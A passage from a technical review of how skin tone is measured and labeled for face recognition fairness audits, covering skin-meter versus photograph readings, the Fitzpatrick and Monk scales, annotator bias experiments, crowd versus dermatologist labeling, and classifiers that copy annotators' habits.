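This design uses race labels to select the faces and measures skin type as the outcome. A tester who grouped the rebuilt pictures by apparent skin tone would put the lightened faces in a lighter group and might miss the error. Labels that describe the original person, whether by race or by skin type, avoid this problem. Grouping the same faces by original skin type would also show whether pictures of dark-skinned people labeled Indian are lightened in the same way, which the comparison of four racial groups cannot show.

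## Skin tone in photographs compared with instrument readings

Most of the studies described so far estimated skin tone from a photograph, often the same one the software was tested on. Howard and colleagues, who test face recognition systems for the US Department of Homeland Security at a site in Maryland, checked how well that works. Volunteers come to the site in person, so the team could measure their skin directly and compare the readings with their photographs. The study covers 345 people, 181 of whom described themselves as Black and 164 as white.

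### The meter and the cameras

The researchers used a handheld skin color meter made for dermatologists, took one reading on each cheekbone and averaged the two lightness (L*) values. They did not clean the skin first, so makeup affected the readings, as it does in a photograph. For the photographs, a program found the face, kept a circular area of it and removed unusual pixels, then averaged the rest and converted the result to L*.

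Howard and colleagues then worked out how much control over the photography is needed to get close to the meter's readings. All the volunteers' photographs were taken at the same site under the same office lighting. Nine automatic camera systems took some of them on the day of the readings in May 2019, and others came from visits one to five years earlier. A trained operator also took one careful portrait of each person with an ordinary webcam and a gray background.

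The team tried two corrections. The first subtracted each camera's average face lightness from its readings and added back the average for all cameras, which removes the difference between cameras that brighten faces and cameras that darken them. The second used the difference in lightness between the face and the gray background, which stays steady when the exposure changes. For example, a face that measures 60 against a background of 70 in one picture, and 50 against a background of 60 in a darker picture, is 10 units darker than the background in both.

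| Photographs | Correlation with the meter | Share of the variation in meter readings they account for |
|---|---|---|
| any camera, any day | 0.45 | 20% |
| one day, corrected for the camera | 0.78 | 61% |
| one webcam, corrected for the gray background | 0.92 | 85% |

The last column is the square of the correlation.

### One face at many lightness values

Across all cameras and days, the lightest and darkest readings of the same person differed by an average of 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for white volunteers, while the two groups' averages were only 13 units apart. In their 2020 talk, Howard and colleagues showed a volunteer whose face measured 32 in one photograph and 80 in another.

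Comparing 38 with 13 somewhat overstates the problem, because 38 is the range across about 18 photographs per person, while 13 is a difference between group averages. A range can only grow as photographs are added. If the readings follow a bell curve, a range of 38 over 18 photographs implies a standard deviation of about 10 units, which is still most of the gap between the groups. The number of photographs also explains why readings of one person varied less in a set of NIST mugshots than at the test site, even though the mugshots came from different cameras, places and dates. The mugshot set has only two or three pictures per person.

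Howard and colleagues also tested how often a single lightness cutoff would put a Black volunteer on the "white" side or the reverse. This happened for 9.8% of people with meter readings, 8% with the webcam portraits and 32% with the loosely controlled photographs. Loosely controlled photographs can therefore badly blur a difference that is clear on the skin, though nobody is proposing to guess race from a lightness cutoff.

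The camera correction produced the largest single improvement. To apply it, a researcher has to know which camera took each picture and have pictures of many people from that camera.

A dermatology study found much worse agreement between photographs and meter readings. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, photographed patients' skin through a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own lamp, and computed the typology angle from the images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19, while repeated meter readings of the same spot agreed at 0.98.

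The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different measures. A correlation is high whenever the photographs put people in the right order from dark to light, even if every reading is too high by the same amount. Weir's measure also penalizes a constant shift, and the dermoscope's lamp settings shifted both lightness and yellowness. Careful photographs are therefore enough for ranking people by skin tone, but measuring the actual color probably requires a meter.

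### Fitzpatrick types against the meter

Howard and colleagues also had each volunteer pick a Fitzpatrick skin type from written descriptions of sunburn and tanning. White volunteers most often chose type III and Black volunteers type VI. Skin type alone accounted for 48% of the variation in measured lightness (R² = 0.48), race alone for 72%, and the two together for 77%.

Race predicted the meter readings better than a skin tone scale did, partly because of the sample. It had only two groups, and their readings barely overlapped, so knowing someone's race placed them near one of two averages. If the team had also recruited people from South Asia, Latin America and East Asia, many would have had intermediate skin tones, and race would probably have explained less of the variation in readings. Race would have explained none of the variation in a sample of only Black volunteers.

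Combining the two groups also made the Fitzpatrick scale look like a better measure of skin tone than it was. Most of its 48% came from Black and white volunteers choosing different types. Within either group, people who chose a higher type had only slightly darker skin. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.51 across all volunteers but 0.23 within a racial group.

The Fitzpatrick scale does poorly even when people answer its questions themselves, and rating it from images adds two more problems. A photograph doesn't show how someone's skin burns in the sun, and the annotator sees only one of the many lightness values that the same face can have. Howard and colleagues advise, "Don't use this measure to evaluate computer vision applications".

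Weir and colleagues asked users of a mobile app to assign Fitzpatrick types to magnified photographs of skin, and compared the answers with types that dermatologists had assigned in person from a questionnaire. The two matched 55.8% of the time, with the highest agreement for type VI (79.6%) and the lowest for type IV (36.1%). *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* points out that ordinary photographs of faces should produce even more mistakes than dermatology images.

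In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) used the individual typology angle (ITA) and its usual cutoffs to estimate skin type for 920 patches of healthy skin from photographs that dermatologists had labeled by type. The estimates matched the dermatologists' labels for 22.9% of patches, while labeling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. The method got none of the type VI patches right, but there were only three.

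The typology angle was also the most common method in the 54 earlier papers that Alipour and colleagues reviewed. Their table lists only 9 of the 54 as accounting for lighting, but it wrongly puts Howard's study, which is largely about lighting and cameras, among the other 45.

### How race takes the place of lightness

The 2021 paper by Howard and colleagues gives the details of the simulation from their 2020 talk, in which models found an effect of race that did not exist. They made up a match score for each of the 345 volunteers, as if a face recognition system had compared two photographs of that person:

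score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + noise

Lightness here is the meter reading, expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Someone whose skin is one standard deviation lighter than average scores 0.01 higher. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. The formula does not include race.

They then analyzed the scores as if they didn't know the formula. They fitted a statistical model with gender, age, lightness and race as possible variables, and used the Akaike information criterion to choose which to keep. This criterion favors models that fit the data well but penalizes each added variable. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing a new sample from the volunteers and new noise. In one set of runs, the lightness values came from the meter, and in another, from the photographs taken by any camera on any day.

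| Source of the lightness values | Models that kept lightness | Models that kept race |
|---|---|---|
| meter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| loosely controlled photographs | 29.2% | 99.6% |

A perfect analysis would always keep lightness and never keep race. With meter readings, the models kept race 16.5% of the time, which is roughly what chance produces, because the penalty is mild enough to keep a useless variable about 16% of the time. The estimated effect of race in those models also averaged close to zero. With the photographs, the estimated effect of lightness averaged 0.003, less than a third of the true value.

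A hypothetical example with four people shows why race was selected over lightness in the models. Each person's score depends only on their real skin lightness, and their photographs are badly exposed.

| Person | Real lightness | Lightness in the photograph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, A | 30 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Black, B | 50 | 45 | 0.80 |
| white, C | 50 | 45 | 0.80 |
| white, D | 70 | 55 | 0.82 |

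A researcher using the real lightness values would see that B and C have the same skin lightness and the same score, so race adds nothing. If the researcher used lightness values from the photographs instead, lightness would seem not to matter, because the two people at 45 average 0.80 and so do the two at 55. Race would seem to matter, because the Black pair averages 0.79 and the white pair 0.81.

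The same thing happened with the 345 volunteers, though less completely. Race accounted for 72% of the variation in their actual skin lightness, and the photographs for only 20%. Race was therefore a better measure of skin lightness than the photographs, and the model used it that way. Adding more people would only make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

If a study measures skin tone from uncontrolled photographs and concludes that race matters but skin tone doesn't, the reason may only be that its skin tone readings were poor. If a study with the same kind of readings finds that skin tone matters more than race, the result is more believable, because errors in the readings make the effect of skin tone harder to detect.

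Conversely, a precise lightness reading could substitute for an unrecorded trait, such as face shape, and pick up its effect. The simulation did not cover this case.

### Commercial systems tested with a meter

The same laboratory has used meter readings to study real systems. In his 2021 slides, Sirotin reported models of match scores for 148 combinations of commercial cameras and matching programs, using volunteers from the 2019 and 2020 tests. Lightness was in 61% of the best models and race in 6%, and every model that included race also included lightness. All the scores came from comparing two pictures of the same person, so these results cannot explain false matches.

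In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) found skin tone effects in 85 of 158 combinations. They also found that scores fell with darker skin among Black volunteers but not among white ones. This may be because cameras start to lose detail only when skin is fairly dark.

In 2025 Cook and colleagues tested two kiosks for processing travelers on 624 volunteers. The first kiosk failed to get a usable photograph of 2 people, and the second failed with 44. Lightness, glasses, head coverings and age predicted the second kiosk's failures, and adding self-declared race did not improve the prediction. The researchers suspected that the cause was the second kiosk's program for finding faces, an old one from the free OpenCV software library, so they ran it on the first kiosk's pictures. For people without glasses or a head covering,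 the program's modeled chance of missing a face was 0.28% for the lightest skin in the sample and 24.34% for the darkest.

A newer free detector found every face in the same pictures. The old detector missed only 0.32% of faces in portraits that staff had taken under controlled conditions. Skin tone made a difference only when the old detector was used on the kiosk's photographs, so a tester who tried it only on the staff portraits would have passed it. The study provides little evidence about groups other than Black and white volunteers, because the team had to combine everyone else into one category.

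### A scale made from meter readings

Testers without a meter need another way to label skin tone, such as the Monk scale. Vemury and Sirotin found that facial lightness among more than 1,000 volunteers ranged from 23 to 66, while the Monk scale's swatches range from 15 to 94. They concluded that some swatches are too light or too dark to match anyone's face. This matters less for labeling images, which is the scale's purpose, because a bright lamp can make skin look lighter in a picture than it is.

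In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) built an alternative skin tone scale from 2,517 meter readings. Its ten swatches are evenly spaced in lightness from 20 to 70. The team used the readings to calculate the usual hue and strength of color for skin at each swatch's lightness.

About 1,750 volunteers then rated their own skin on the new scale, the Monk scale and the Fitzpatrick questionnaire. One step on the new scale corresponded to 4.9 units of measured lightness, against 7.4 for Monk and 14.7 for Fitzpatrick, so the new scale separates people more finely. A model using measured skin color, race and test conditions accounted for 61% of the variation in answers on the new scale, 57% on Monk and 30% on Fitzpatrick. The new scale's advantage over Monk is small by that measure, but it is clearer for light skin,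 where the Monk swatches people chose were further from their measured color.

The volunteers also rated photographs of eight people, each taken by three cameras on the same day. Faces from one camera were on average about 22 units darker than the same faces from another. The volunteers' ratings differed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 units between the cameras with the lightest and darkest images, so people evidently correct for exposure, which averaging pixels does not do. But they also rated white people as lighter than Black people with the same measured skin tone, and the new scale reduced this bias without removing it. Another laboratory needs to test the scale on more faces, because this test used only eight and was run by the laboratory that designed the scale.

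### Skin tone in rendered faces

Video games and virtual meetings often build a digital person from a photograph, and any error in reading the skin color carries over into the new image. Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these errors in *True to Tone*. They first read the skin color in 827 studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database, using four methods. One averaged the color of two squares on the cheeks, and another grouped the pixels of the whole face by color and averaged the lightest groups. The other two repeated these methods after a program called TRUST had estimated the lighting from the whole picture and removed it.

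They then applied each color to the skin of a realistic character in Unreal Engine, a program for making games and films. Using two ways of recoloring and three lighting setups, they produced 19,848 images. For each image, they compared the typology angle of the rendered face with that of the original photograph. The median error was about 12 degrees for the lightest of the six skin tone classes, and it rose with each darker class to about 49 degrees for the darkest. Most faces from the two darkest classes fell into a lighter class after rendering.

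Lighting made the biggest difference. The median error for the darkest class was 11 degrees with lighting that imitated the original photograph and 54 degrees with a standard frontal light. Removing the lighting from the photographs first helped partly, cutting the error for the darkest class from 57 degrees to 37 with the whole-face method.

Some of the rise in error from light to dark skin may come from the typology angle itself, which is very sensitive to lightness near an L* of 50. Raising lightness from 65 to 70 changes the angle by about 8 degrees when yellowness is 15, while raising it from 40 to 45 changes the angle by about 18 degrees when yellowness is 10. Equal errors in lightness can therefore produce larger errors in the angle for darker skin. Nobody measured the people in the portraits with a meter, so the "correct" skin tones are also readings from photographs.

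The team chose the correct tone for each portrait by taking the class that most of the four readings agreed on. For 18.62% of the portraits, no class had more votes than the others, even though these were studio portraits with controlled lighting and neutral expressions. The skin tone class that software reads from a less controlled photograph therefore depends partly on which program the researcher chose.

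### What a skin tone label from a web image can support

*TrueSkin* (2025) uses a portrait taken under strong red light to show how much apparent skin tone can differ from a person's real skin tone. The skin pixels are red, but a small shadowed area in the middle of the face suggests that the woman is pale. Web images usually have no gray background, known camera or other pictures from the same session, so neither of Howard's corrections is possible.

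A label from such an image can still support a claim about images, for example that a program fails more often on faces that look dark in the picture. Claims about people need more care because labeling errors can hide differences between groups. For example, if a program fails on 2% of people with lighter skin and 20% of people with darker skin, the groups are the same size, and bad exposure puts a third of each group in the other one, the measured rates become 8% and 14%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 6. An audit with random labeling errors therefore probably understates any gap it finds, and it may miss a gap entirely.

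Exposure errors can bias an audit, because an underexposed photograph makes skin look darker and also gives the software less detail to work with. Failures caused by underexposure are then concentrated in the "darker" group, and the audit could report a skin tone gap for software that handles all well-exposed faces equally.

Web image labels are weakest as evidence that race matters apart from skin tone, because Howard's simulation produced that same result falsely. To test this, a tester should photograph volunteers with one camera against a gray background, or measure their skin with a meter. Both methods require recruiting people instead of reusing the web photographs that most fairness tests rely on.

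## Experiments on the people who assign skin tone labels

Few researchers can bring the people in their photographs to a laboratory, so in most fairness tests an annotator looks at each picture and picks a skin tone. Researchers often prefer skin tone to race because they consider it more objective. Experiments suggest that it is only partly objective, because annotators' beliefs about a person's race affect the skin tone they choose.

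### How researchers documented their labels

Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 whose authors labeled skin tone. Nine papers described the labeling procedure, analyzed how uncertain the labels were (for example, how often two annotators agreed) and gave the number of images at each skin tone. The other 41, including *Gender Shades*, left out at least one of these. Thirty-four had no analysis of uncertainty, 10 did not describe the procedure, 8 did not name the scale, and 7 did not make clear who the annotators were. The figure of 34 may be too low, since the review also states that none of the 41 analyzed uncertainty.

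In seven of the 41 papers, the dataset's creators labeled the images themselves, and only two of those papers explained how. In another paper, the researchers found that everyone in their dataset had Fitzpatrick type III skin, and they did not change the dataset. The review excluded many papers that warned about poor performance on dark skin but never labeled skin tone.

Thirteen of the 50 papers recorded both race and skin tone. Most used race as background information or to choose which images to label, but four used racial words as the skin tone values. One had a category called "Asian-skin". Another sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks", and a third into "Black", "South Asian", "Northern Asian" and "White", on the grounds that people from one region have similar skin. Researchers can't use a dataset with "Black" as a skin tone to study differences among Black people,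 and studying those differences was one of Buolamwini and Gebru's main reasons for using skin tone.

The first author alone chose and classified the papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have classified them differently. This probably doesn't affect the main finding, because it is easy to check whether a paper names its scale.

### Scale order and visible faces

Barrett and colleagues tested how much the labeling procedure matters in an experiment with 165 people in the United States. They recruited 153 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Because 84.2% of that group were white, they added 12 people through personal contacts, which lowered the white share to 78.2%. About 11 of the 165 were Black.

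The experiment varied the skin tone scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), the order of its color swatches (light to dark or dark to light), and the type of image (portraits or medical photographs of skin conditions that showed no face or only part of one). Each annotator labeled six images under one of the eight combinations. They marked the lower and upper ends of a range on a continuous line above the swatches instead of choosing a swatch, and could mark a wide range if they were unsure.

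This design separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single answer would mix together. Annotators who mark narrow ranges in different places are each confident but disagree, while annotators who all mark the same wide range agree that the picture is hard to judge.

| What varied | Agreement between annotators | Width of each annotator's range |
|---|---|---|
| portrait or skin photograph | higher for portraits (p = 0.002 and 0.003 for the two ends of the range) | no significant effect alone |
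| order of the scale | no significant effect | narrower from dark to light (p = 0.029) |
| Fitzpatrick or Monk | no significant effect | no significant effect alone |
| scale combined with image type | no significant effect | significant (p = 0.010) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Each analysis tested six effects, which made it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. A stricter threshold that accounts for this is about 0.008. The p-value for the effect of image type on agreement is well below this threshold, while those for the effects on range width are above it.

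Barrett and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of scale order. Annotators marked the lower end first, and most had light skin, so on a dark-to-light scale they may have found it easier to rule out tones unlike their own. The unusual order may also have made them pay more attention. Barrett and colleagues also argue that most skin tone scales, by starting with the lightest tone, repeat a social ranking that puts light skin first.

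Annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their answers or on the width of their ranges. They tended weakly to choose tones closer to their own, which accounted for at most 10% of the variation. The experiment had so few dark-skinned annotators that it could easily have missed a real effect.

Annotators may agree more on portraits because a face shows them more skin and gives more clues about the lighting. Barrett and colleagues suggest that seeing a face may also lead annotators to judge race along with color. An annotator who decides that a person is Black might choose a tone darker than the person's skin. If most annotators did this, they would agree more but be less accurate, so high agreement doesn't rule this problem out.

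The experiment can't settle the question because the two sets of pictures differed in more than whether they showed a face. The skin photographs came from a medical collection and showed diseased skin, which some annotators found upsetting. A better test would use the same portraits with and without the facial features covered. Another would show annotators people of different races whose skin measured equally light on an instrument.

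### Equal skin, different ratings

In the study that produced their ten-step scale from skin color meter readings, Cook and colleagues also ran a version of the second test. They used photographs of eight people, the lightest- and darkest-skinned Black and white women and men they could choose. The lighter-skinned Black people and the darker-skinned white people had similar meter readings, so two pairs differed in race but had about the same skin lightness.

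About 1,500 volunteers rated the faces, half on the Monk scale and half on the new one. On both scales, they rated Black people about two steps darker than white people, after adjustment for measured lightness, hue and the camera. On the Monk scale, this gap was equivalent to 17.6 units of lightness (L*), while measured skin in the study ranged from about 30 to 70. Average ratings on the new scale were below 4 for every photograph of a white person and above 4 for every photograph of a Black person. The lightness of the faces in the photographs did not divide by race in this way.

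Black, white, Asian and Hispanic raters all showed the same pattern. Black raters chose tones about a third of a step lighter than white raters did, but this difference was small compared with the effect of the pictured person's race.

The estimate depends heavily on the two matched pairs, and something other than race could have made the Black faces seem darker. Cook and colleagues cite research in which redder lips made facial skin look lighter and darker lips made it look darker. They also cite evidence that perceived race affects how light a face looks, even in grayscale pictures.

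The volunteers' ratings of their own skin are harder to explain by facial features. White volunteers rated themselves lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured lightness did, by the equivalent of 8.6 units on the Monk scale and 6.0 on the new one. They weren't judging a stranger's face, but they knew their own race and probably had an idea of what skin tone goes with it. Schumann and colleagues cite research in which an observer's political affiliation also affected how light or dark someone seemed.

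Simple features of the task also affected the ratings. Volunteers who saw the scale on a white background instead of a gray one rated their own skin about 0.7 steps lighter on the Monk scale and 1.1 steps lighter on the new one.

The effect of race on skin tone labels is large enough to change an audit's results. Suppose a Black woman and a white woman have equally light skin, but annotators place the white woman at 4 on the Monk scale and the Black woman at 6. A tester who calls tones 1 to 5 lighter and tones 6 to 10 darker would put them in different groups. If software failed on the Black woman because of her face shape, the tester would count the failure as evidence of a problem with dark skin. Race labels would also have separated the two women, so in this case the skin tone labels reproduce the grouping they were meant to replace.

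### Photographers and crowds on the Monk scale

Schumann and colleagues, who include Ellis Monk, are more optimistic about annotators. They built MST-E, a set of 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 people who together cover the whole Monk scale. A photography company took all the pictures of each person within four hours, so their skin had no time to tan, but varied the lighting, pose and expression. Monk chose the picture that best represented each person's skin tone and approved its label. The team then matched each chosen picture with one of the same person in different lighting.

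The researchers first recruited five portrait photographers in India and five in the United States. They chose photographers over dermatologists because, in a pilot, dermatologists tried to judge the skin under people's clothes. The photographers labeled the well-lit pictures first and the harder ones about a week later, so that they would not remember their answers. The Indian group's median label was within one step of Monk's label for 88.9% of the pictures, and the American group's was within one step for about 83%.

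For one of the people pictured, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. But the two groups differed significantly on only three of about 36 pictures, and chance alone would produce one or two such differences, so this is weak evidence of a difference between countries.

In a larger experiment, five trained but non-expert annotators in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) labeled every picture. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in labels comes from differences between the people pictured rather than between annotators. Within each country, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 for the well-lit pictures and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the harder ones.

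The answers differed significantly between countries, which the researchers attribute to people interpreting the steps of the scale differently. But the differences were modest, and in every country the median answer was on average less than one step from Monk's label. With all five countries combined, the median answer was within one step of his label for 18 of the 19 people. The researchers repeated the exercise with 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of web photographs, and agreement within each country was about as high (0.875 to 0.91).

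These figures are less reassuring than they seem. On a ten-step scale, random guesses would be within one step of the correct answer 28% of the time. The correct answers are also Monk's own judgments, not meter readings. If most people see Black faces as darker than white faces of the same skin tone, and Monk does too, annotators who make the same error will look accurate. The team chose people of varied ethnicities to help annotators separate skin tone from race, but comparing annotators with an expert can't show whether the annotators did so.

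### How many annotators to use

Three annotators per image is usual. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten when the images are difficult or of unknown quality, with at least two from each of five regions. They consider one annotator per region enough for well-lit images, or when researchers can combine answers across several pictures of one person. They also suggest using annotators from the region where the software will operate, though they did not test this.

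They based the numbers on the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliable an average becomes with more annotators:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one annotator and k is the number of annotators. If one annotator has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of ten has about 0.91. For the 86,809 Open Images faces, going from three annotators to ten would raise the number of answers from about 260,000 to about 870,000.

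The formula treats annotators' mistakes as independent, so that one person's overly dark answer cancels out another's overly light one. Using ten annotators is good advice for reducing random error and regional quirks, but it will not remove a bias that nearly all of them share. Cook and colleagues had about 250 raters of several races for each photograph on each scale, and the ratings still differed by race.

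### Dermatologists, crowds and a formula

In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested whether experts label skin tone better than other people do. Three dermatologists assigned Fitzpatrick types to 320 textbook photographs of skin conditions. Crowds of workers from two labeling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, labeled the same photographs, as did a program that computed the typology angle from the pixels and converted it to a Fitzpatrick type.

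| Compared with each of the three dermatologists | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| typology angle program | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Two dermatologists looking at the same photograph chose different types almost half the time, though they rarely differed by more than one type. The crowds' labels correlated with the dermatologists' labels about as well as the dermatologists' labels correlated with one another. The program did much worse, even though the researchers had set its cutoffs to match the dermatologists' labels as closely as possible.

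Part of the crowds' success came from the procedure, which rewarded workers for agreeing with experts. The researchers used a dermatologist's labels to start the process, and Centaur Labs counted only workers who matched at least 40% of reference labels. Workers could also dispute the dermatologist's labels, and did so in 12 cases. In five of these, both crowds and a second dermatologist agreed that the first dermatologist's label was off by one type.

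The Scale AI labels for the textbook pictures were also based on an unusually large number of answers, at least 378 per picture. When Groh and colleagues drew random samples of these answers, the correlation with the first dermatologist averaged 0.74 with 3 answers per picture and 0.84 with 12, and leveled off near 0.88. But when Scale AI labeled Fitzpatrick 17k, a public dataset of 16,577 dermatology images, most images got about four answers. The Fitzpatrick 17k labels that other researchers use are therefore probably less reliable than the correlations in the table suggest.

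Small differences in labeling can greatly change how many people are counted in a skin tone group. The two crowds' labels for that dataset were within one type of each other on 85% of the images. Yet Centaur Labs' workers labeled 5,561 images as type I, the lightest skin type, almost twice as many as the 2,947 labeled type I by Scale AI's workers. This difference has little effect on the correlation between the two sets of labels, because both crowds put the images in roughly the same order.

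Agreement was much worse on the roughly 9% of images where the two crowds differed by more than one type. On a sample of 70 of these, the dermatologists' correlations with one another fell to between 0.59 and 0.66. The crowds' correlations with the dermatologists fell to between 0.32 and 0.63, and the program's fell to about zero. Groh and colleagues recommend using crowds for most images and sending the disputed ones to experts. This makes good use of experts' time, but it would miss images on which everyone agrees and is wrong.

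### Scales that people find inclusive

An annotator can only choose from the tones on the scale. Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: the six Fitzpatrick types, Monk's ten tones and the 40 shades of the makeup brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents, especially women, people of color and those with darker skin, considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two. Respondents felt about equally well represented by the Monk and Fenty scales, although Fenty has four times as many shades.

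This supports using Monk instead of Fitzpatrick, since the people who found the Fitzpatrick scale least inclusive are those whom fairness tests are often meant to protect. It does not show that annotators use the Monk scale more accurately, because feeling represented by a scale is different from matching skin to it. Barrett's experiment found no significant difference in annotator agreement between the two scales, and annotators' average ratings on them were closely related.

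Preferences also depend on the background color behind the scale. Cook and colleagues asked volunteers whether the Monk scale or the researchers' own new scale matched their skin better. On a gray background, every racial group preferred the new scale. On a white background, Black volunteers still preferred it, but Asian, Hispanic and white volunteers preferred Monk. In both studies, a designer of the scale that did well was also an author.

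### One annotator's labels for 3,564 people

In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 42,313 images of 3,564 people labeled on the Monk scale. Unlike MST-E and *FACET*, it may be used to train software. They combined seven existing collections of face photographs and gave each person one label for all of their pictures, so a dim photograph can't give the same person two different skin tone labels.

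One expert annotator labeled all 3,564 people, using pictures from MST-E as references and following a ten-page protocol that prohibited guessing from race or lighting. Two others independently labeled 1,000 of the people, 100 for each tone. Annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation for the same labels was 0.939, partly because the sample covers all ten tones evenly, which makes the differences between people large compared with the annotators' disagreements.

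Using one annotator makes the labels consistent, but the dataset then records one person's idea of where each tone begins. The two checkers could catch random mistakes and personal habits, but not a habit that all three people shared. The rule against considering race is sensible, though the annotators could still see each person's face. Nobody tested whether the rule worked, and people may not be able to follow it. Cook's raters had been asked to match a complexion, not to judge race.

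Matias and colleagues then trained a classifier, SkinToneNet, to predict these labels and tested it on people who were not in its training data and on other datasets.

| Test images | Same tone as the label | Within one tone |
|---|---|---|
| *Skin Tone in the Wild* | 43% | 87% |
| MST-E | 40% | 86% |
| *FACET* | 27% | 70% |
| Casual Conversations v2 (videos of volunteers) | 26% | 71% |
| random guessing | 10% | 28% |

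On its own dataset, the classifier matched the labels about as often as the human checkers did, which is near the best result to be expected with labels this uncertain. Its accuracy was much lower on FACET and Casual Conversations v2, which other annotators had labeled. Differences in the photographs probably explain some of the drop, and differences in how the annotators assigned labels may explain the rest.

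With each tone weighted equally, the classifier was within one tone 90.1% of the time when it received the whole picture and 75.6% when it received only the skin of the face. Matias and colleagues think the surroundings help it allow for lighting, as they would help a person. But the whole picture also includes hair, face shape and background. Most of the darkest-skinned people in the dataset came from one collection, CASIA Face Africa, so the classifier could have learned to associate dark skin with features common in that collection, or even with its cameras.

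Barrett's annotators also agreed more when they could see a face, which has the same two possible explanations. Matias and colleagues mapped the image areas that most influenced the classifier and found that it relied mainly on the face and nearby skin. This makes it less likely that the classifier used the background as a shortcut, but it doesn't separate the effect of a face's color from the effect of its other features.

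In another of their experiments, a classifier got the exact skin tone right 90.5% of the time when pictures of the same person appeared in both the training and test images, but 35.6% of the time on people it had never seen. It had evidently learned to recognize particular people and recall their labels instead of judging skin tone. Near-perfect results in earlier work on skin tone classifiers may have the same cause.

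### When software learns annotators' habits

Matias and colleagues used their classifier to audit several popular face datasets, including CelebA and VGGFace2, and found that none had many people with tones 6 to 10. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) automated skin tone classification to make large audits of generated images practical.

The finding about face collections is probably broadly right, since the shortage is large and people have found similar shortages by hand. The exact share of each tone is much less certain, because a classifier that identifies the exact tone only a quarter to two-fifths of the time can distort the proportions. A larger collection does not help if the classifier tends to err in one direction.

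A classifier trained on people's labels also learns the habits that produced them. If annotators tend to place Black faces two steps too dark, the classifier can reduce its training errors by learning which facial features go with the darker labels. It will then add the two steps to every similar face in a collection of millions. When three annotators label a picture, readers can see any disagreement, but a classifier usually gives one answer, and the same one every time.

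A dermatology study provides evidence that software copies a habit of this kind, though its labels were for signs of disease instead of skin tone. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined about 2,200 images in which dermatologists had marked such signs. Among images of the same disease, the odds of a label for redness on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. For example, if dermatologists marked redness in 60% of images of light skin, they would mark it in about 20% of images of dark skin. They probably missed some redness on dark skin, where it is harder to see.

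The team trained a model on these labels without giving it anyone's skin type. On images outside the training set, the model also predicted redness less often on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 0.25. When the team converted its predictions into yes-or-no answers, the ratio was 0.17, the same as in the dermatologists' labels.

They then tried three standard methods for finding wrong labels, all of which rely on a model trained on the labels being checked. All three were worse at finding missed redness than a simple rule based only on the name of the disease. One method flagged labels that reported redness about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, but flagged labels that reported no redness only about half as often on dark skin as on light skin. Acting on these flags would have deleted more redness labels from dark skin and made the problem worse.

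Some of the difference in redness may be real, since images of the same disease can show different stages or treatments. Li and colleagues looked for confirmation in captions by other dermatologists, but there were too few images to settle the question. The model had no information about whether the pattern was correct, so it would have copied it either way.

The same could happen with skin tone. If annotators label Black faces too dark, a classifier trained on their labels will make the same error, and it will look accurate when tested on labels from similar annotators. Schumann and colleagues mention a cheaper alternative to having ten annotators label each image, in which a model learns each annotator's habits and predicts the labels that person did not give. This would preserve disagreement between annotators, but the model would also reproduce any bias they share.

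A researcher can detect a shared bias only with information from outside the labeling process. For example, the researcher can run the classifier on photographs of volunteers whose skin tone has been measured with a meter, comparing pairs who have equally light skin but describe their race differently. If the classifier consistently labels one group as darker, the researcher can estimate the size of the bias and correct for it. This test requires a record of each volunteer's race, even if the researcher plans to report results only by skin tone.

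## Race labels given by others and race declared by the person

Onlookers assigned the race labels in most large face datasets, because the datasets' creators took the photographs from the web and never met the people in them. Onlookers in the United States usually agree with Black and white people about their race, but less often with members of smaller groups. In Latin America, onlookers often disagree with members of large groups too.

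### Four datasets with the same categories

People do not all use the same rules when they label the race of a face. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested how much these rules differ between four datasets that fairness researchers often use: FairFace, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) and Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild (LAOFIW). All four have categories for Black, white, Asian and South Asian people, though the names vary slightly.

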